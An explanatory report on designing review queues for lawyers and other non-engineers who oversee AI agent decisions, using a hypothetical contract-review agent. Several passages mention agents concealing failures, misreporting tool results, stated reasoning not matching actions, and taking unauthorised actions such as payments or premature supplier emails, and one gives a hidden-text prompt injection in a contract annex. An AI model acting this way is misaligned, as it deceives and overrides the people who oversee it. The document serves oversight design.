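# Designing review interfaces for non-engineers who oversee queues of AI agent decisions

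## What the reviewer of an agent's decisions is asked to do

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over several steps, choosing and using software tools as it goes. Most agents today are built on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. Companies have begun to give agents work that office staff used to do, such as reading incoming documents, looking things up in databases, updating records, and writing to customers and suppliers. Companies often have a person check the results because agents make mistakes and, in some settings, because the law requires it. The agent's decisions go into a queue, and a reviewer opens them one at a time and approves, changes or rejects each. Each item in the queue is called a case and consists of one decision and the material a person needs to judge it. The reviewer is often a specialist in the subject, such as a lawyer or an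 insurance claims handler, who is unfamiliar with the software.

There is no agreed definition of an agent. In *Agentic AI*, an overview for the French data protection authority, Darous (2026) cites an OECD report of February 2026 that lists around ten competing definitions. Darous concludes that the decisive feature is the ability to act and so change the state of other systems, such as a mailbox or an appointments calendar. This is what matters to a reviewer, because an agent may already have sent a letter that a chatbot would only have drafted.

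### One decision, from instruction to review

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. The model works out a next step, uses a tool, observes the result and takes it into account when choosing the following step. Each use of a tool is a tool call, a request to other software to do something such as search a database, edit a file or send an email. The model receives a description of the available tools along with its instructions, and it writes a request that names the operation and the details, such as which file or address to use. Ordinary software, not the model, then carries out the request and returns a result. Some agents instead work a program's normal screen, using screenshots and simulated mouse clicks. They can reach more programs that way, but Zhu and Cai note that it becomes harder to establish what a given click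 was meant to do.

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a company's legal department uses an agent to check supplier contracts against company policy. For each contract, the agent proposes to accept the supplier's terms, amend them or escalate the contract to a senior lawyer. It makes 300 decisions a day, of which 12 are wrong, though a real department would have to estimate the number of errors. Three lawyers each have six hours a day for review, or 1,080 minutes in total, so if they review every decision, they have 3.6 minutes for each.

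One of the day's contracts is with a firm that will run the company's warehouse software. The main agreement is 30 pages long, and the department stores its three annexes, ten pages in total, as separate files. Company policy forbids suppliers from limiting their liability to less than a year's fees.

The agent has a standing instruction to compare each contract with the policy and propose a decision. It makes six tool calls. It opens the main agreement, which comes with a list of the annexes, and looks up the policy on liability. It then opens Annex 1, on prices, and Annex 2, on the installation timetable. The supplier's insurance certificate is missing, so the agent emails the supplier to ask for it and adds that the company has no objection to the other terms. In the last call, it enters the contract in the department's register as "terms checked". It then proposes "accept" on the grounds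 that clause 14 limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, which meets the policy.

Clause 14 does exactly that. But Annex 3, on service levels, limits the supplier's liability for lost data to one month's fees, and under clause 2 the annexes prevail over the main agreement. The right decision was therefore "amend", but the agent never opened Annex 3.

The case now reaches one of the three lawyers. What she can find out quickly depends on the trace, the record of the agent's steps that the interface shows her: stated reasons, tool calls, their results, perhaps screenshots. Behind the trace there should be a fuller log, though even a complete log can be useless to a lawyer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, advises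 developers to log inputs, every tool call with its details and outcome, and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The report treats making that record understandable to the people who rely on it as a separate task.

Part of the trace may be the model's chain of thought, the text it produces as it works towards an answer. This text reads like an explanation, but it may not reflect what determined the answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on agents whose stated reasoning did not match what drove their actions, and on agents whose reports concealed failures. In the warehouse contract case, by contrast, every line of the trace is true. The fault is a missing tool call, so a lawyer who checks only the steps on the screen will find nothing wrong with them.

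### Many steps instead of one answer

Reviewers of earlier AI systems had a narrower job. Mitchell and colleagues trace the change from systems that produce a single prediction or risk score, to systems that write text, and then to agents. If the department had bought a system that only predicts how likely a supplier is to deliver late, the lawyer would have one figure to accept or doubt. A drafting assistant would give her more to do, because a proposed clause has no single right version and may contain invented facts, but the draft would have no effect until she used it.

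The reviewer has to judge the agent's one-word proposal, which rests on a series of steps she did not take, any of which could contain a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that make up tools, call real tools with the wrong inputs, or misreport what a tool returned, and such errors carry through into later steps. In the contract example, the agent might have opened last year's version of the agreement or looked up the policy for a different kind of supplier, and its stated reason could still read just as well.

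Steps that are acceptable individually can also be wrong in combination, as Zhu and Cai observe of sequences of permitted tool calls. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws attention to failures that emerge only across many of an agent's actions. If an agent accepted a slightly weak liability clause from each of forty small suppliers, every case might pass review while the company built up a risk that no lawyer had approved. A queue that presents cases one by one is poorly suited to showing such a pattern.

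The reviewer also sees steps that have already had effects. By the time the lawyer opens the warehouse contract, the supplier has an email saying that the company has no objection to its terms. If she now chooses "amend", she corrects the proposal but also reopens a point that the supplier has reason to think is closed. Mitchell and colleagues list more serious cases, of agents deleting files, making unauthorised payments and exposing private data.

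The most direct evidence of what reviewing agents' work is like comes from software development. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, nearly all of whom used coding agents at least several times a week. Some said the agent's code was hard to review because they had not written it. One who wanted to change a font size first had to spend "quite a bit of time" working out the code. Some also felt they had to reread everything after the agent made a correction, because it might have changed other parts too.

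These are self-reports from July and August 2025. Of the 17 developers, 12 worked at the same company as the researchers, and none was a lawyer. Unfamiliar text should trouble lawyers less, because they regularly read other people's drafts. But the re-reading problem probably applies to them in full, because an agent told to fix clause 14 may well change clause 9 too.

### Before, during and after

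A person can review an agent's work before it acts, while it works, or afterwards. For review before an action, the agent stops at a checkpoint, which *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines as a point where execution pauses to obtain human permission, clarification or other input. In monitoring, a person watches the agent work and can halt or redirect it. In review afterwards, the reviewer can correct or undo the finished work. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers also did a good deal before the agent started, setting limits on what it could do and agreeing on a plan with it. In a legal department, whoever configures the agent would do much of this, and the lawyers would contribute the policy.

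The timing of a review determines what the reviewer can notice. Zhu and Cai point out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later step, and that someone who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the agent had asked the lawyer to approve the plan "compare the agreement and its annexes with the policy", she would have had no reason to object.

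Monitoring looks the least promising for a queue like this one. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely watched their agents in real time, and the researchers suspect this was because the agents' tasks were small and finished quickly. A single contract is a small task too. If six tool calls per contract are typical, the department's agent makes 1,800 a day, and three lawyers could not follow them and do any other work.

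In the lawyers' queue, a lawyer must approve a contract before anyone signs it, but the same lawyer, on the same screen, reviews the email and the register entry after the agent has acted. When an agent takes an irreversible action and only then asks about it, Zhu and Cai call the exchange "notification rather than control". The email comes close to that, because the company can send a correction but the supplier has already read the original. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that undoing an agent's actions may be impossible when they are consequential and irreversible.

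The obvious fix is to make the agent ask for approval before it sends anything outside the company. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends this kind of confirmation before high-impact actions. Waiting for approval delays the work, and an organisation that cannot tolerate the delay has a reason to cut back the review. The paper also proposes pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. The agent could then keep comparing clauses while its email to the warehouse supplier is on hold.

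### What a lawyer brings to the task, and what she usually lacks

The department gives this work to lawyers because they know the policy and the reasons for it, can read a contract, and can estimate what a cap of one month's fees would cost the company after a serious loss of data. They also know that a term in an annex can override the main text. A software engineer with the same trace might notice sooner that the agent had opened only two of the three annexes, without realizing that this mattered.

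The lawyer usually doesn't know how the software works or how it typically fails. Little in her training would lead her to expect that an agent can receive a list of three files, open two of them, and then write about the contract as though it had read all of it. Developers have more experience to draw on. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described knowing what the agent gets wrong and what it gets right almost every time, and others treated an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. The researchers expect the difficulties they recorded to be worse for people who understand agents less accurately. That is plausible, but they did not interview any such people, so it remains a conjecture for lawyers.

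What a reviewer learns from one agent may also not apply to the next. Zhu and Cai stress that an agent's behaviour depends on the software around the model as well as the model. Even a product that a lawyer knows well could behave differently after the supplier changes its tools or settings.

Developers also have better tools. They can run tests on an agent's code, compare the new version with the old line by line, and often restore the old one if the change fails. For these reasons, Zhu and Cai regard software as unusually easy to inspect, though they add that tests cover only part of what a program should do. A lawyer can compare two versions of a contract, but there is no test to run on it, so somebody has to read it.

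The lawyer has little time to read the contract properly, since 3.6 minutes for 40 pages is about five seconds a page. If a proper reading took half an hour, the three lawyers together could read 36 of the day's 300 contracts. In most cases she will rely on the proposal, the stated reason and the trace, and open the contract only to confirm a point or two. She will probably turn to clause 14, because the agent cited it, and find it as described.

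At this point she is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Here the evidence is in Annex 3, one click away in the file. If she had made her own list of terms to check before she saw the word "accept", she might well have opened the annex.

The habit of accepting proposals is hard to resist because 24 of every 25 are correct. A lawyer who spends 3.6 minutes on each will see an error about once every 90 minutes. Attention tends to slacken over that time, and the wrong proposal will look much like the others.

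## Deciding what counts as meaningful review

A company whose three lawyers approve 300 contracts a day can truthfully say that a person reviews every decision. Laws and policies usually require more, which they call "meaningful" or "effective" review, but a designer can't tell from either word what to build.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition that designers can use. It treats "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as synonyms. According to the paper, oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, so it is effective when the overseer is in a position to reduce risk. The overseer needs causal power, epistemic access (roughly, knowing enough), self-control and fitting intentions, and all four are necessary.

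### The four conditions in the warehouse case

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The lawyer has it over the signature, because nobody signs the warehouse contract until she approves it, but not over the email, which the supplier received before the case reached her. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to do something, such as a broken stop button. In the lawyers' queue, this could be a "reject" button that returns the contract to the agent, which then proposes "accept" again on the same grounds. A designer can check for this by rejecting a test case and following it to the end.

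Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. To review the warehouse contract, the lawyer needs to know that the agent never opened Annex 3. She has the expertise to see why that matters, but the agent's proposal gives her no reason to check.

Self-control, in this sense, is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through with it, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. A lawyer's mind may also wander by her eightieth contract of the day. Sterz and colleagues class time pressure differently, as a threat to knowledge and sometimes to causal power. It also needs a different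 remedy, because a break restores a lawyer's attention but gives her no more time for each contract.

A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risk and gives other interests their due weight. Most lawyers presumably start out this way, but the job can weaken these intentions. If the head of the department judges them by contracts closed per day, the time they spend reading annexes counts against them. The interface can also discourage careful review. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overriding a system may let a bad output stand if they doubt they could justify the override. A page where "accept" takes one click but "amend" takes a written explanation encourages this. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and theories of job design, adds that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely,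 though designers can't stop someone who means to do the job badly.

Sterz and colleagues derived these conditions from argument and earlier literature, and did not test them on reviewers. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. The conditions are therefore more useful for identifying inadequate review than for confirming that a review is adequate. A designer can see from the warehouse page alone that the lawyer lacks access to what she needs, but someone would have to test whether reviewers catch errors on a better page to learn whether it gives her enough.

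### What the laws require of the reviewer

The EU's AI Act comes closest to specifying an interface. The European Commission's *Article 14* (as amended to 27 July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, the organisations that use these systems ("deployers") must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

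Sterz and colleagues compared a near-final version of Article 14 with their four conditions. They found counterparts for causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but almost nothing on intentions. They also noticed that the list of measures covers understanding the system's output but not its input. That omission matters in the warehouse case, where the lawyer interprets "accept" correctly but doesn't know which documents the agent read. One could argue that the duty to let overseers detect "anomalies" covers a missing tool call, but a provider could easily read it more narrowly.

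These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Most systems in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendment also softened the duty on staff training, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it.

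Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions about individuals that are reached solely by automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for a company to avoid this restriction by having an employee confirm what the computer proposes. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Bird & Bird's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that the obligation therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

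The judgment concerned a score that one company sold to another, so it doesn't settle how the law treats a reviewer who works alongside the agent. But it suggests that a person at the end of the process carries little legal weight if the result nearly always follows the machine's. This is a problem for a queue in which nearly all proposals are correct, because even diligent reviewers will agree with the agent most of the time, as careless ones would. A company that wants to show its reviewers are diligent will need better evidence than its approval rate.

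The UK dropped the general prohibition on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Companies may now make most significant decisions about people automatically if they provide safeguards, including a way to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data. The rules apply where there is "no meaningful human involvement", a phrase that the data protection regulator, the ICO, interprets in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). For involvement to be meaningful, according to an article for employers on the legal directory Chambers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change it.

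British organisations apparently struggle with this, since the ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. More guidance is on the way. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that a code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027. In October 2026 the ICO also began collecting evidence on AI agents in particular, according to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

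California has the most explicit definition. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions, which Mondaq dates from January 2026, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules do not apply to a business if a person is sufficiently involved. That person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, as National Law Review describes, and have the authority to change the decision. A lawyer who reads only the agent's stated reason would not meet the requirement to analyse other relevant information, which in the warehouse case includes Annex 3.

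An earlier draft of the rules, CPPA (2024), would also have covered scores that a human reviewer used as a primary factor in a significant decision. Under the final rules, a business with such a reviewer can avoid the obligations altogether if the reviewer meets the definition. That gives businesses a reason to overstate how meaningful their reviews are. Under the SCHUFA judgment, by contrast, heavy reliance on a score brings the score within the law.

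### What binds the legal department

None of these laws is likely to govern the review of the warehouse contract. Supplier contracts are not among the AI Act's high-risk uses. The rules on automated decisions protect individuals, not companies like the warehouse software supplier, and the first UK test listed by the law firm Wiggin is whether the system makes a decision about a person. The rules could apply if the agent started to assess freelancers or sole traders, and they are much more likely to apply to a claims handler who reviews refusals of personal insurance claims. Heaton stresses that the department also remains responsible for any personal data the agent handles, such as the names and addresses in its emails.

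The lawyers' professional duties do apply to the contract. In Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, the American Bar Association applied its model rules of conduct to generative AI. A lawyer who relies on a tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification may breach the duty of competence. Lawyers with managerial authority must set clear policies on using these tools, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that staff comply. The opinion is advisory, and each US state adopts and enforces its own version of the rules. Lawyers outside the US answer to their own professional bodies.

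The association says the appropriate amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. One of its examples is close to the lawyers' queue. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if she has first checked its summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate. The department would then rely on that test to find the agent's errors, and a sample of contracts without annexes would have revealed none. The example also concerns only summaries, and an agent that writes to suppliers needs its actions checked too.

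### Review in name only

The best-known example of nominal review comes from health insurance. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the US insurer Cigna that checked whether Cigna would pay for the tests and treatments on a claim, given the patient's diagnosis. If not, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign off denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents ProPublica obtained, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

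Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was a simple matching tool, not AI, that sped up payment for routine procedures, and that it reviewed claims only after treatment, so nobody was refused care. Cigna is partly right about the technology, since checking a sound fixed rule once may achieve more than checking each result. But a doctor who signs a batch of claims has not judged each one. The doctors had the authority and medical knowledge to do so, but could not have used either at 1.2 seconds a case.

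The lawyers in the example have 180 times as long per case and can still miss Annex 3, so a minimum reading time would rule out the worst practice but would not make the review meaningful. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) calls oversight "procedural theater" when it is present in the workflow but too thin to work as a safeguard. He thinks time pressure and productivity targets in government agencies push officials towards routine acceptance. A legal department with a daily quota has the same pressures.

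### Who takes the blame

Suppose the supplier loses the company's data and owes only one month's fees. The company's records will show that a lawyer approved the contract. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a 2019 paper, quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Elish argues that the person in a complex automated system may end up bearing the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system malfunctions, whether or not anyone intended this.

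The lawyer has time to read only a few contracts in full, and nothing marked this one out. She could have opened Annex 3 in this case, and in hindsight she should have, but a fair judgment has to consider whether she could have done the same for every contract.

Sterz and colleagues' account leads to a similar conclusion. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control with respect to it. On this account, a lawyer without access to the relevant facts is not fully responsible, but a manager who knew about the workload and could have changed it may be. They caution against treating their account as a statement of the law, and a court or professional body could well take a stricter view of the lawyer.

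Reviewers seem to sense the problem themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash than participants who had one. The study measured perceptions in an experiment far from a law office, but its results count against the idea that putting someone's name on a decision is enough to make her feel answerable for it. Storing a record with each approval of what the case page displayed and how many cases the lawyer had to decide that day would give reviewers modest protection, because an investigator could then tell whether a reviewer was careless or had been given an impossible task.

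### Regulating the screen or the result

Since the existing laws leave so much open, some researchers want regulators to specify parts of the interface. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 publicly available agent systems and picked out six design patterns that a regulator could require:

- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions;
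- controls to interrupt the agent or take over from it;
- a "watch mode", in which a person must supervise sensitive steps directly;
- rules that users can set, for example on when the agent must ask for approval;
- a memory that users can inspect and correct;
- for agents with deep access to a computer, a display of whether the closed environment around them is still secure.

Laws already regulate some parts of interface design. Several countries require marketing emails to contain an unsubscribe button, and accessibility law governs how people with disabilities can operate a screen. Feng and colleagues argue that such rules also force changes to the underlying system, since a stop button complies only if the system can stop. Many developers already provide some of these features because users like them, but a rule would keep developers from removing them later for convenience or under market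 pressure. Feng and colleagues would first require the features that developers have least reason to offer.

Even if the warehouse case page had most of these features, the lawyer would still approve the contract. She could have interrupted the agent, but she knew of no reason to. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that stated reasoning may not match what drives the agent, that too much detail can overwhelm people, and that a person told to watch may not pay attention. They did not test whether the patterns help users catch errors, and they call for such tests before regulators act.

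Spatola wants public bodies to look at results by testing whether users can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and by continuing to monitor for over-reliance while it is in use. He reports that in his own research, tools that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on them missed even obvious errors, a problem that a check on the day of installation would not have detected.

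A rule about results is harder to check than a rule requiring a stop button, which an inspector can confirm exists in a few minutes. To measure results, someone has to know which decisions were wrong, and there must be enough of them for the result to be reliable. An organisation that tests its staff only on obvious mistakes will also get a misleadingly high score.

Rules that require specific interface features seem right for the few controls that no review could succeed without, such as approval before an agent sends a message that nobody can recall. Beyond those, evidence that reviewers catch errors should count for more than any list of features. Article 14 already combines the two approaches, since it sets a general duty to make oversight effective and also specifically mentions a stop button.

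### A checklist for the case page

A department can put these questions to its own interface, whether or not a law obliges it to.

1. Does the case reach the reviewer before the agent does anything irreversible? If not, does the page list what the agent has already done?
2. When a reviewer rejects a test case, does the outcome actually change?
3. Can she see which documents the agent did not open, as well as those it did?
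4. Can she open the original documents from the page, and does her workload leave time to read them when she needs to? California's definition depends on this.
5. Is it about as easy to amend or reject as to accept, and do her targets leave her free to do so?
6. Has she had training in how this agent goes wrong, and may she overrule it without asking anyone? Article 26 of the AI Act requires competence, training and authority for high-risk systems.
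7. Has anyone tested, after months of use, how many known errors reviewers catch?
8. If she misses an error, will the stored record show whether she had a realistic chance of finding it?

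## Choosing which decisions a person sees, and when

Three lawyers can't read 300 contracts a day properly, so some contracts will get less attention than others. Without a plan, which ones get less will depend on the order of the queue and how tired the lawyers are. The department can choose better by working out in advance how each of the agent's actions could affect the company and how likely the agent is to get it wrong.

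### Listing and rating the agent's actions

Choosing which decisions a person sees starts with a list of everything the agent can do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for software teams, recommends finding the decision that turns proposed work into an outside effect, such as publishing something, changing data or contacting a customer, and naming the person responsible for it. The legal department has three such decisions: sending an email outside the company, adding an entry to a register that colleagues rely on, and signing a contract.

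Someone who knows the business then rates each action for the harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it, how sensitive the information or relationship is, and how uncertain the agent's performance is. Rough ratings will do, since they only sort actions into a few groups. For the contract agent, they might look like this:

| Agent's action | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Sensitivity | Uncertainty | Review |
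|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a contract or policy | Low | Nothing to reverse | Medium | Low | None, but keep a log |
| Ask for a missing document in fixed wording | Low | No | Low | Low | Standing approval, with spot checks |
| Send a supplier any other email | High | No | High | High | Approval before sending |
| Enter "terms checked" in the register | Medium | Yes | Low | Medium | Batch review |
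| Propose "accept" or "amend" | High | Until the company signs or replies | High | Varies by contract | Approval for risky cases, a random sample of the rest |
| Propose "escalate" | Low | Yes | Low | Medium | A senior lawyer decides |

The table separates emails that request documents from emails that make statements about contract terms because the message to the warehouse supplier did both, and only the statement was risky. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, allows standing approvals for routine operations if each one is narrow and someone can revoke it. Approving "all emails to suppliers" in advance would let risky statements about contract terms go out without review.

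The agent's proposal has its own row because rating tool calls can't catch steps the agent fails to take. In the warehouse case, the agent's mistake was not opening a file, which left no action to attach an approval step to.

The Singapore Consensus report similarly recommends structured human decisions at defined intervention points, since people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. At these points, a person can stop, change or redirect the agent's work. The points are chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The organisation using the agent picks a mixture of approval before actions, monitoring, batch review and oversight assisted by other AI systems. The report also cites a Singapore government framework that names four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by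 the user. The trigger for unusual behaviour might have applied to the warehouse contract, if the agent normally opens every annex.

The report would also let organisations relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible, but reliability is hard to prove when reviewers miss errors. If the lawyers catch only 4.8 of the day's 12 errors, the department will record an error rate of 1.6% when the true rate is 4%, and could relax the requirements based on the lower figure.

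### Where each kind of review works and fails

Reviewing plans takes the least effort of any form of review, because a lawyer can approve one plan for hundreds of similar contracts. The lawyer can also stop a wrong approach before the agent starts, but won't catch errors in how the agent carries out a sound plan, such as the one with Annex 3.

Approval before an action is the main protection against irreversible effects, so outgoing emails and signatures should require it. Each request holds up the work and takes a lawyer's time. Luo and Leon-Garcia warn that review quality falls when requests come too often or under time pressure, and the Singapore Consensus report notes that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both worry about users who approve prompts without scrutiny. The department also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. If the system approved them automatically after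 an hour, actions would go ahead unreviewed when lawyers were too busy to respond. AWS recommends passing unanswered requests to another reviewer or falling back on a safe default, typically blocking the action.

Reviewing finished work in batches lets a lawyer compare similar cases and notice patterns, such as the same weak liability clause in forty small contracts. But the agent has already acted by then, so batch review suits actions that someone can still reverse. Batch review also makes it easy to approve everything at once, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did with denials.

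Reviewing a random sample takes little effort and can reveal errors that nobody expected, but it misses most errors. Ten contracts drawn from the day's 300 would contain 0.4 errors on average, so most days' samples would contain none.

Some actions, such as opening a file, need no review. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* adds a level between no review and approval, in which the agent acts and then notifies someone. That works only if the person can still reverse the action when she reads the message. Exemptions from review can also go out of date. For example, opening a file is no longer harmless if the IT department gives the agent access to personnel files.

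### Picking cases by fixed rules

The ratings put every proposal to accept a contract in the same row, so the department still needs a way to choose which contracts a person reviews. It could write rules that send a lawyer every contract above a certain value, every contract with a new supplier, and every case in which the agent did not open all the listed documents.

Lawyers can understand, debate and change review rules based on facts such as contract value. AWS wants the final decision on risk to come from fixed rules, because a language model that reads the same material as the agent can be misled by it. For example, a supplier could hide a sentence in an annex stating that the contract is routine and needs no review. A model might act on that sentence, but it would not affect a rule based on contract value.

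A rule helps only if someone has thought to write it. A rule about unopened documents would have sent the warehouse contract to a lawyer, but most departments would probably write one only after an annex had cost them money.

Luo and Leon-Garcia describe systems in which the agent can also request review, and so can the software that coordinates several agents, for example when costs mount. The agent's requests help only if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

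### Picking cases by the model's confidence

The agent could attach a confidence figure to each proposal, and the department could send lawyers the proposals with the lowest figures. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the proposals are right, so that nine in ten of those marked 90% are right. It discriminates if right proposals tend to get higher figures than wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. If the agent marked all of the 300 proposals 96%, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 288 of them are right, but the figures would not help the department choose which ones to send.

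Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

Models are generally poor at estimating their own chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents built on three models attempt 100 software tasks, then asked the same models to judge the finished work. The models predicted success in 61% to 77% of cases, but the agents had succeeded in 22% to 35%. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report that a newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, gave itself an average chance of 62% on 87 open mathematics problems it had picked as promising, and solved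 10% of them.

A queue can still work despite this, because it only needs the cases in roughly the right order. The evidence on ordering is mixed. In Khaitan and colleagues' study, the AUROC was 0.71, and the 17 problems with the highest scores included four of the nine that the model solved. Kaddour and colleagues found AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.58 when models judged finished work, and they warn against accepting work automatically based on such scores. Asking the models to look for faults improved the ordering for two of the three, but the gains were not statistically significant.

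*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that confidence scores separated models' right answers from their wrong ones well on standard question sets. The scores came from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers or from a separate self-evaluation. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on one narrow task, guessing an author's age, and for three of them higher confidence went with more mistakes. For those three, sending the low-confidence answers to a person would have selected the answers more likely to be right.

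The closest match to the contract agent is *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), an audit of six models that searched a folder of invented finance documents, including mandates and committee minutes, to answer 41 questions. Sánchez asked each model every question three times, with the relevant documents buried among others. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90 or more for 118 of its 123 answers, and 19% of those were wrong. A reviewer who checked only the answers below 90 would have seen 4 of its 26 errors. Scores from Fable 5, an Anthropic model, were more spread out. A reviewer using the same cutoff would have read 31% of its answers and seen 14 of its 23 errors.

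These counts come from a small test by one author, with a scoring program that marked some correct answers wrong. The headline figure was that 72% of wrong answers across the six models had confidence of 80 or more, but the share fell to about half under a provisional rescoring. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that one model's confidence is as useful as another's.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports similar evidence from legal questions. It tested GPT-6 Luna on choosing the holding of a case, the legal rule that a court's decision establishes. When no option was correct, the model still picked an option 60% of the time, with average confidence of 91%. Discarding answers below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong picks, but the researchers stress that finding such a threshold requires examples with known answers.

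The department could therefore use confidence as one signal among several, after testing it on past contracts that lawyers have read in full. It would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, found that newer models were not always better calibrated.

### Training a model to hand over

Developers can set a confidence threshold without changing the model, or they can train a model to decide when to hand a case to a person, which is called learned deferral. *LoMASA* (2026), which describes a sales assistant with a person as the last stage, uses the simpler method, with thresholds set to meet a target error rate. Learned deferral may work better if the organisation has enough cases with known outcomes.

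Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to predict at each step whether it would complete its task. In three simulated settings, including household tasks and online shopping, its AUROC rose from around 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a predictor that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the output scored 0.79 to 0.86, and matched or beat the trained model in two of the settings. This is consistent with the developers' habit, described earlier, of treating an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. A legal department could count steps without training a model, but flagging long runs could miss an agent that skips an annex, because skipping it shortens the run.

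Learned deferral also depends on what reviewers find. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns while in use, from human feedback that arrives late and covers only the cases people see. If reviewers miss an error in one of those cases, the system wrongly learns that the case was safe.

### How many errors three lawyers can catch

The number of errors the department catches depends on three quantities:

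Errors caught = errors present × share of errors sent to review × detection rate

The detection rate is the share of wrong decisions shown to reviewers that they recognise as wrong. Suppose the lawyers catch 40% of the errors they see when they spend 3.6 minutes on each contract. If they review all 300 contracts, they see all 12 errors and catch 12 × 1 × 0.4 = 4.8 of them.

Now suppose that 12-minute reviews catch 80% of the errors in the contracts reviewed. The lawyers' 1,080 minutes are enough for 90 contracts. If they use 80 of these reviews on the riskiest contracts, and those contain 9 of the 12 errors, they catch 12 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 7.2 errors.

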